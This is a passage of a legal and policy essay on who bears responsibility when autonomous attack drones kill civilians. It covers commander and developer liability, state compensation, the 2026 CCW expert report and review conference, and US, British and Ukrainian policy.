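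Article 28 still applies when people under the commander commit the crime. If he learns that his crews are adding ambulances to their target profiles and does nothing, he is responsible for their crimes, whichever ambulance the software picks. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can definitively bear responsibility because the machine, its developers and its operators all share in the decision.

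### The developer

Sparrow gives two reasons why a developer may not be to blame. If the developer has told the army about a weakness in the software, the army takes responsibility when it uses the weapon anyway. And if the machine is truly autonomous, its makers are no more responsible for what it does than parents are for what their grown-up children do.

The comparison with parents doesn't suit software that stays the same after its developers finish it. The point about warnings is sound, but only if the warning gives a commander enough information to make a decision. A table showing how often the software mistakes ambulances for lorries, at several distances and in bad light, does that, while a line in a manual saying that "misidentification may occur" is almost useless to him. A developer who has such figures and hides them is more to blame than a commander who trusted the developer.

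Developers also make choices that look technical but affect who dies. They decide which pictures to collect, how to label them and what score the drone needs before it attacks. Bo notes that software makes biased errors when some kinds of data are missing from its training. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody taught a drone to treat propane tanks as targets, and so helped choose what to attack.

A prosecutor would have to connect a developer's work with a death that might occur years later and far away. Bo thinks this will depend on what the developer could foresee, and warns that an opaque system may make it impossible to trace the cause. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps others commit a crime is generally liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A developer who knowingly builds software to find ambulances for an army that attacks them might meet that test, but one who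 carelessly builds a poor lorry detector wouldn't. Bo also raises the possibility that officials who review new weapons badly could be criminally responsible.

### The component supplier

Somebody who sells a general-purpose computer has even less control over its use. Nvidia isn't to blame for three deaths just because Russian drones contain a few of its boards. But its duties may grow as reports of such use accumulate. Once a company knows that certain resellers supply drone factories, and could stop selling to them at little cost, it has a choice about supplying those factories that it didn't have before.

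Blame probably increases along the supply chain, because a trader who relabels several hundred boards for a Russian arms maker knows far more about their use than Nvidia does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it becomes harder to identify who is responsible when many people and technical components share a task. But the trader, the developer and the commander could each deserve a great deal of blame, since blaming one doesn't reduce what the others deserve.

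The ICC tries only individuals, so it couldn't try Nvidia as a company. It could try the trader, but if he only wanted money and didn't care what the drones hit, he probably lacked the purpose of helping a crime. Prosecutors would find it easier to charge him with breaking export controls, because they wouldn't have to prove anything about the deaths.

### Unlawful class, wrong object, failed flight

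Whether anyone is to blame also depends on what went wrong. The machine's choice matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

Suppose first that planners order a drone to attack ambulances because they want to stop the enemy from treating its wounded. The software correctly recognises an ambulance and hits it. The planners didn't know which ambulance it would choose, but any would have served their purpose. They knowingly ordered an attack on a protected vehicle, so the machine's choice gives them no moral or legal excuse. The responsibility gap here is very narrow. A planner might escape blame if good intelligence had wrongly convinced him that the enemy was moving troops in those ambulances, but he could have made the same mistake with a weapon he aimed himself.

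The responsibility gap is widest when the target class is lawful but the software mistakes a civilian object for a member of it. Whether anyone is responsible then depends on what people knew, as the table shows for the ambulance at the depot.

| What people knew | Who is to blame | Likely result under Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed that the software confuses ambulances with lorries, and the commander launched it near ambulances anyway | The commander | Probably no conviction unless judges accept recklessness or the error was virtually certain |
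| The developer found this error and hid it | The developer | No knowledge on the commander's part, and probably no criminal purpose on the developer's |
| Nobody tested the software on ambulances | The commander and whoever approved the weapon | No conviction, because negligence isn't enough |
| Careful tests found no such error, and few civilians were nearby | Nobody | No crime |

Only the last case is a responsibility gap. In the other three, somebody is to blame, but a conviction for a war crime is unlikely. An army could still discipline its own people for negligence, but only if it chose to. Most of what critics call the responsibility gap in these cases is therefore an accountability gap, and it results as much from the definition of war crimes as from the software.

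In the third kind of case, the software recognises a lawful target correctly, but the drone hits something else on the way. The choice of target didn't cause the death. As with an artillery shell that falls short, responsibility depends on how often this type of drone had crashed, what lay under its route, and whether the crew could have sent it another way. Somebody who knew that one flight in five ended in a crash and sent the drone between apartment buildings is to blame if it hits one. If the drone had a good record and an unsuspected fault brought it down, perhaps nobody is to blame.

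The Zaporizhzhia strike may have involved both an unlawful target and a failed flight. If the planners knew that the petrol station was civilian, they could be convicted even though the drone hit a wall first, because the crime is directing an attack at a civilian object, whether or not the weapon reaches it. They would also be morally to blame for the three deaths, since they had no good reason to put anyone at risk. If they instead had sound evidence that the station supplied the Ukrainian army, their responsibility would depend on what they knew about the drone's ability to fly through a city. In both cases, it matters little whether the software or a planner picked the propane tank.

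### Heller, Bo and the mistakes of human soldiers

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal that human soldiers don't meet. Heller (2023), as Bo quotes him, points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime if he is wrong. The same is true of a soldier who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap from autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one we already have. He expects it to be smaller, because he thinks machines will eventually misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

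Bo agrees that the existing gap is large but doesn't think we have to accept it. In her view it persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to pursue other cases and assume that some mistakes are inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on an ordinary air strike, where the person who estimates the casualties may feel that the commander pressed for a low number, while the commander believes that he relied on good information. When civilians die, everyone involved can tell himself that he isn't to blame. Bo expects AI to make this worse by adding more people and steps.

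She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because few statistics exist on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and because human and machine errors are often connected, as when an operator trusts a wrong label. At the time of her reply, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that psychologists have learned a good deal about how soldiers make mistakes, even if they can't run experiments in real combat. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He says autonomous weapons may take decades to meet that standard in dense cities, or may never meet it. He doesn't return to Bo's argument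 about accountability.

They may both be right, because there are two ways to measure the gap. Suppose that in 100 attacks, human crews hit ten civilian vehicles, and somebody is to blame for two of those errors. In another 100 attacks, well-tested drones hit five, and nobody is to blame for any. The number of errors for which nobody is to blame falls from eight to five, which supports Heller, but their share of all errors rises from 80 to 100 percent, which is the kind of result that Sparrow and Bo fear. It would be odd to prefer ten errors to five just because somebody is to blame for two of the ten. So if the drones kill fewer civilians, the gap alone is a weak reason to reject them. However, tests would have to show that the drones Heller has in mind kill fewer civilians, and they haven't shown this for the recognition software described so far.

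Software errors are also more likely than a soldier's to repeat, since every drone with the same software may make the same mistake. Once a drone has hit an ambulance, a commander who hears what happened and launches the same drones near ambulances cannot call the next such strike unforeseeable. But he will hear about the first one only if somebody investigates, and an army can easily avoid finding out if the drone transmits nothing.

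### Blame that falls on the nearest person

People can also be too quick to find someone responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Bo uses, studied aviation accidents and found that control over flights had shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. When supposedly foolproof technology failed, the nearest human operator got the blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

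A junior drone operator is an obvious person to hold responsible. His name is on the launch order, and if a guidance system requires a PIN, a log may show that he entered it. There may be no comparable record of who set the threshold at a factory two years earlier, or who decided to save money by testing the software only in summer. Investigators who follow the best evidence could therefore blame the person who had the least influence. They could also blame an operator who had a veto but only four seconds to use it. Bo mentions the "forced error," a human mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable.

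Approval by a human can have the same effect. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli personnel sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Cove notes that the Israeli army called the magazine's figures baseless. Lavender listed targets but did not launch weapons itself. But if the magazine's report is accurate, the approving officer had little chance to find an error, while his superiors could say that a human had made the decision.

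ITSS Verona, a group that studies international security, suggests holding the combatant who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for grave breaches, as with any other weapon. This rule is simple and gives soldiers a reason to be careful. It is fair to a crew that chose the area and knew the error rate, but if a soldier knew neither, it would close the accountability gap by punishing someone who isn't to blame. Sparrow foresaw this problem and argued that the only way to do right by the dead may be to treat the officer unjustly.

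### Assigning responsibility before launch

One response is to decide who is accountable for what before the weapon is used. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues for a mechanism to assign accountability across the whole life of a weapon, from development to use. The article in The Cove proposes more specific procedures for strikes that AI recommends. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the software version and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a certain level of risk. Every AI-recommended strike would leave a record for later review.

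For an area order, the record could name the person who answers for each of the main decisions:

- why the class of objects is lawful to attack in this place
- where the boundary runs, how long the search lasts and how old the pictures are
- which version of the software the drone carries, what its threshold is and which errors the tests found
- what lies under the route and how often this type of drone crashes

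A signature can show what the signer knew, but it can't make him guilty of an error he couldn't have foreseen. If a commander has signed a page that lists the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle as 60 percent, he can't later claim that he didn't know the risk. A prosecutor could use the page as a starting point for proving knowledge, and an operator could use it to show that somebody else had set the threshold.

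Commanders may avoid asking for figures they would rather not sign. The procedure therefore has to forbid a launch when the test results are missing, and make someone answer for the omission. Officers must also be free to refuse to sign. If headquarters replaces an officer who refuses with one who will sign, the people who made that decision should have to put their names on the record too.

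## What states answer for and which rules they have agreed

A state may have to pay compensation when its army's drone hits an ambulance, even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A party that violates the protocol or the Geneva Conventions owes compensation "if the case demands", and the victim's family doesn't have to show that any particular soldier was guilty.

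### How a state can be responsible when no person is guilty

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and then owes full reparation for the harm.

A state is responsible for the acts of the crew that launches the drone and of the officers who set the search area, even if they disobey orders. It isn't automatically responsible for the acts of a private software firm, but it is responsible for its own decision to buy the firm's software and use it in an armed drone.

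Showing a breach is harder. The Commission's articles do not generally require intent or negligence, so whether fault matters depends on the rule in question. For example, a state breaches the duty to verify a target only if its forces did less than everything feasible. But several people's failures can count together. Suppose a developer left ambulances out of the training pictures, a staff officer used a day-old photograph, and a commander drew the boundary 50 metres too wide. A prosecutor might be unable to convict any of them, while a claims tribunal could find that the army as a whole hadn't done everything feasible.

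State responsibility covers most of the cases in which a criminal court would acquit. If nobody tested the software on ambulances, or the developer was an army engineer who hid the results, the state has probably breached its duties. The case is harder if careful tests revealed no error and the drone killed the ambulance driver anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the duty of distinction. The state owes the driver's family compensation only if it does, and otherwise the family has no claim against anyone.

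In principle, state responsibility closes most of the accountability gap but not the responsibility gap. That may satisfy people who care mainly about compensation and deterrence, but it is a poor response to Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for each death.

### Why compensation often fails in practice

States sometimes compensate victims' families without accepting legal liability. The United States did this in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed eight years earlier, when its warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. It settled only after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice.

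The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia have few places to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have consented. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, almost four years before the strike. Courts in other countries usually treat a foreign state as immune from claims about what its army did in a war. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012, when Germany complained about Italian judgments over Nazi crimes. Ukrainian courts have allowed claims against Russia since 2022, but a family that wins in Kyiv will struggle to collect the money abroad.

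Even if a court would hear their case, the families would need evidence of a breach. Russia holds most of that evidence, including whatever its planners knew about the petrol station.

### Claims bodies for Ukraine

The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, addresses part of this problem. It records claims for harm that Russia's wrongful acts have caused in Ukraine since 24 February 2022, including the death of a close relative. It can't decide the claims or pay them. In December 2025, more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the claims and set the amount of compensation due.

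Such a commission could make the drone's software legally irrelevant. Because Russia's invasion was itself unlawful, a family might only have to show that a Russian attack killed their relative, not that the planners failed to verify the target. The UN took this approach after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Security Council made Iraq liable for all direct losses from the invasion, and a UN commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants from a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

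But Iraq had lost the war, and Russia can veto any similar resolution in the Security Council. Western states have frozen Russian central bank reserves since 2022, but freezing them doesn't transfer ownership. A commission can tell the families what Russia owes them, but it can't pay them unless governments agree to use that money or Russia pays under a peace settlement.

The approach also depends on which side started the war. If a Ukrainian drone in Crimea mistook a bakery's lorry for an army lorry, the driver's family couldn't use these bodies, which deal only with Russia's wrongful acts. The family would need to show that Ukraine had broken the law of war.

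### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a broader remedy called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay damages. In 2016 she argued that states should pay damages when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, whatever the weapon. Under the 2022 proposal, the ambulance driver's family would receive compensation even if everyone had been careful.

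It could also change what an army buys. At $6,000 each, the reported price of a Hornet, 100 attack drones would cost $600,000. If on average one launch in ten killed a civilian, and the state had to pay $500,000 for each death, the expected compensation for launching all 100 would be $5 million. Better software or a smaller search area that halved the deaths would then save $2.5 million, more than four times the price of the drones.

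War torts face serious objections. A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. A state defending its own territory would have to pay for lawful strikes against an invader, which might make it fight less effectively. An aggressor that refuses to pay for unlawful killings won't volunteer to pay for lawful ones. War torts would therefore work best for states that already investigate their mistakes, and would need a treaty that hardly any military power seems ready to sign.

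### What the Geneva experts agreed

The states negotiating in Geneva took a more modest approach to accountability. Their Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text changed until shortly before adoption. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the Chair on the definition from 31 August and a revised draft from 3 September.

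The Chair presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, and 26 states commented on it, according to the United Nations transcript. Most speakers paraphrased the report, so their statements are better evidence of what it covered than of its exact wording.

Under the report, "control and human judgment" are necessary to ensure that states use these weapons lawfully. Italy said that people can exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in the new word order "human" no longer clearly describes "control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece said during the debate on the draft that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Dropping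 "context-appropriate" removes the demand that control suit the situation, though the phrase could also have been used to justify very little control.

The December draft recommended that states limit the types of target, where and for how long the weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes on its own. It also recommended a defined perimeter and a restriction to "military objects". None of the delegations that listed what the report had lost named these limits, which is weak evidence that at least some survived. Norway said that the report lists only some of the measures for keeping human control, and the ICRC's delegate complained that it restates general principles without turning them into operational guidance. The December draft introduced its limits with "should", so in that form they would not have bound a drone crew.

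The principle that accountability can't pass to a machine stayed in the text. During the last round of debate, Peru had praised it as a major achievement, together with a requirement for a responsible human chain of command (United Nations transcript). The December draft also required states to have effective internal means of investigating incidents, but contained nothing on compensation for victims. After the adoption, Mexico said it would have liked stronger results on accountability, and France listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects that need more work.

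### What states deleted or weakened

The table compares the December draft with the report as delegations described it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Unpredictable effects | No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects | No such prohibition, according to the ICRC and Brazil |
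| Changes during a mission | The weapon may not significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Missing, according to France and Norway |
| Changes to the weapon | States should review changes that significantly affect how it selects targets | Missing, according to France and Ireland |
| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Missing, according to Ireland, Cuba and Panama |
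| Accountability | People and states can't transfer it to machines | Kept |

Losing the prohibition on unpredictable effects matters most for area orders. The prohibition would have applied to a crew that sends a drone to search a busy road without knowing how often its software mistakes vans for lorries. General law may still forbid that attack, because it bans weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires. But a specific rule would have been easier to invoke, and Brazil complained that the final version doesn't even recognise this existing obligation.

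The group did not agree on a rule for when and how states should review changes to a weapon. This matters in practice because engineers may retrain recognition software within days. The United States said the group hadn't had enough time to reach agreement.

Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba also regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability. Brazil said every earlier version of the text had included it. The December draft doesn't use those words, though it asks states to ensure that users can anticipate a weapon's effects. Ireland said specifically that the language was in the version of 5 June 2026, so states appear to have added it in the spring and removed it by September. A traceability rule could have required drones to keep a log on board, but without one an army is free to buy drones that record nothing.

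States probably removed some of this in the last hours before the adoption. That afternoon, Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, France and Norway listed limits on changing those parameters among the missing elements. If the paragraph contained those limits, states must have removed or weakened them that evening. This fits Austria's complaint about last-minute changes.

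At least one change strengthened the text. In the December version, states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. According to Turkey, this had become "must" just before the text was adopted, though Turkey insisted that each state would conduct reviews only as its existing obligations require. Softer wording was still common elsewhere. Australia asked the group to restore the word "realistic" to a passage about simulations, because realistic tests help people judge whether a weapon will be lawful to use (United Nations transcript).

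Delegations disagreed about how much remained in the text. France saw clear prohibitions and the basic division between weapons to ban and weapons to regulate. Cuba said this division was missing, and Brazil said the prohibitions had been diluted. The three descriptions are mostly compatible if the text repeats general prohibitions from the law of war but leaves out the prohibition aimed at unpredictable weapons.

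### The report applied to an area order

Suppose a crew orders a drone to search an army depot for fuel lorries. On the Chair's reading, the report's definition covers the drone, because the crew has chosen a class of object and the drone will choose the lorry. The Chair's explanation isn't part of the report, but it has some weight because Colombia and Ireland both said that future work should include it.

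The report doesn't forbid this order, but it repeats the crew's existing duties not to attack civilians or use an inherently indiscriminate weapon. If the crew has good intelligence, draws the boundary inside the fence and limits the search to 20 minutes, it can plausibly claim to exercise control indirectly, even without a live link. Turkey stated for the record that references to control should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and no state objected at that meeting.

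But the same crew could claim indirect control over a drone that searches ten kilometres of public road for two hours. Delegations mentioned no maximum area, time or error rate. There is also no agreed rule on whether the drone may widen its search by itself after finding nothing, or whether the army must review software it has just retrained. A lawyer would have to answer these questions using the general law on verification and precautions, and governments disagree even about how sure an attacker must be.

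The report isn't binding either. Panama called the report's elements "of course, not binding" and warned that nobody may interpret them in a way that weakens existing law. For now, a state that ignores them breaks the law only if another rule already forbids what it does.

### Arguments for and against a treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide how to exercise that control.

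Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, but its position lets the government that launches the drone decide the most disputed question, which is what counts as human control. Austria argued that many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and the Zaporizhzhia strike gives that concern some support. If Russia may decide that sending a drone to a petrol station with a list of target types counts as human control, a requirement for human control prevents very little.

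The United States emphasized unfinished work more than opposition to a treaty. It wanted states to clarify how existing rules apply, share their national practice voluntarily and give smaller groups time to discuss legal and technical issues. It also noted that these weapons had been hard to define because the technology changes quickly and a definition can easily cover too much or too little. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes states as sharply divided in March, when several pressed for binding language on human control throughout a weapon's life. By November, the United States was among the states opposing a binding agreement, according to press reports from the review conference.

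In September Turkey went further, saying it didn't want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument or a basis for one. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it feared that other states might later treat the word "must" as proof of customary law that binds it anyway. It also wanted assurance that nobody would have to share source code or training data. India, also outside the protocol, warned against stigmatising new technologies and asked for more time to deliberate.

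Supporters of a treaty replied that more deliberation wouldn't settle the disagreements. The experts had already met for more than ten years, and Norway argued that states could resolve the remaining issues during negotiations. Norway wanted both binding rules and practical guidelines, so it didn't insist that everything go into a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties.

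Singapore made the best case for caution. It shares the hope for binding rules, but doubts that a treaty would be effective if the states that build and use these weapons stayed out. A treaty without Russia would not have stopped the drone from flying to Zaporizhzhia. Such a treaty might still affect what other states buy and sell, and give them a common standard for criticising Russia. The 1997 mine ban grew out of a similar impasse in the CCW. Neither Russia nor the United States joined the ban, but it made mines much less acceptable elsewhere.

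Some states that want a ban would not extend it to area orders. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, France would prohibit "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would regulate "partially autonomous" ones through measures across their life cycle. A drone that soldiers send to a fenced depot would almost certainly count as partially autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone may well have too, since people chose where it went and what it looked for.

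The ICRC's proposals would have more effect. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. The first rule would forbid attacks on soldiers like the one near Bakhmut that a drone maker described. It would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose known target types were objects. The second rule would have forbidden that drone's attack, because a propane tank at a petrol station isn't military by nature, even if an army buys fuel there. The December draft's restriction to "military objects" could have allowed the attack if the station was serving the army.

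A limit to objectives that are military by nature would stop an army from sending such a drone after a civilian lorry carrying shells, although that lorry is a lawful target. A person would have to pick that target. This drawback seems acceptable, since recognition software can't detect the shells.

### What the review conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that this fell short of repeated appeals from the UN, humanitarian organisations and many governments to start negotiating binding rules.

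Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block the proposal.

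The main dispute about the mandate was over the verb "negotiate". Some delegations objected to it, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a mandate "to elaborate within two years", and that the conference president also referred to the "elaboration" of an instrument. The difference between "develop" and "elaborate" may come only from translation, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either.

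Neither verb commits a government to accept a treaty, but the new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the experts formulated only "elements of an instrument". They can now work on the instrument itself and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said that a binding outcome was "still open", but states that oppose one can take part for two years and then block it.

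Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate negotiations, and noted that 163 states had voted the month before for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. That vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members. Far fewer states, about 100, were reported to favour binding rules soon, partly because the CCW has only 128 parties and partly because a state can support an instrument without wanting it to be binding. The full Assembly normally takes the final vote on the committee's resolutions in December, and the resolutions it adopts don't bind states.

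If the Geneva talks fail in 2028, supporters could negotiate in the General Assembly or in a separate process, where no single state would have a veto. Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work. Supporters would then have to choose between a weak text that Russia might accept and a stronger one that it would almost certainly reject.

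### National rules in the United States, Britain and Ukraine

Until states agree on more, national policy largely determines whether an army may give a drone an area order.

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to choose each target. Designers must make a weapon finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or ask an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems that people supervise. An American crew could therefore lawfully receive a drone that chooses its targets within an assigned area, if those officials had approved it.

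In 2022 Britain's defence ministry required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepted that people could provide this by setting a weapon's operating limits instead of watching it in real time. It also said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop them. The government has since reportedly been considering whether to drop the requirement that humans choose targets. The 2022 wording already left room for a drone that searches a fenced depot, so dropping the requirement might affect such a mission less than it appears. It would matter more for a drone that hunts over a wide area, where a general promise of human involvement might otherwise lead a commander to require a person's approval.

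Of the three states, Ukraine has the strictest stated rule and the strongest reason to relax it. Its rule is that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. If "target" means the individual object, the rule would exclude area orders, which is hard to reconcile with the tests in Crimea. But Ukraine could keep the wording and still allow area orders by counting approval of a map square and a type of vehicle as the final decision. British or American officials could interpret "involvement" or "judgment" in the same way.
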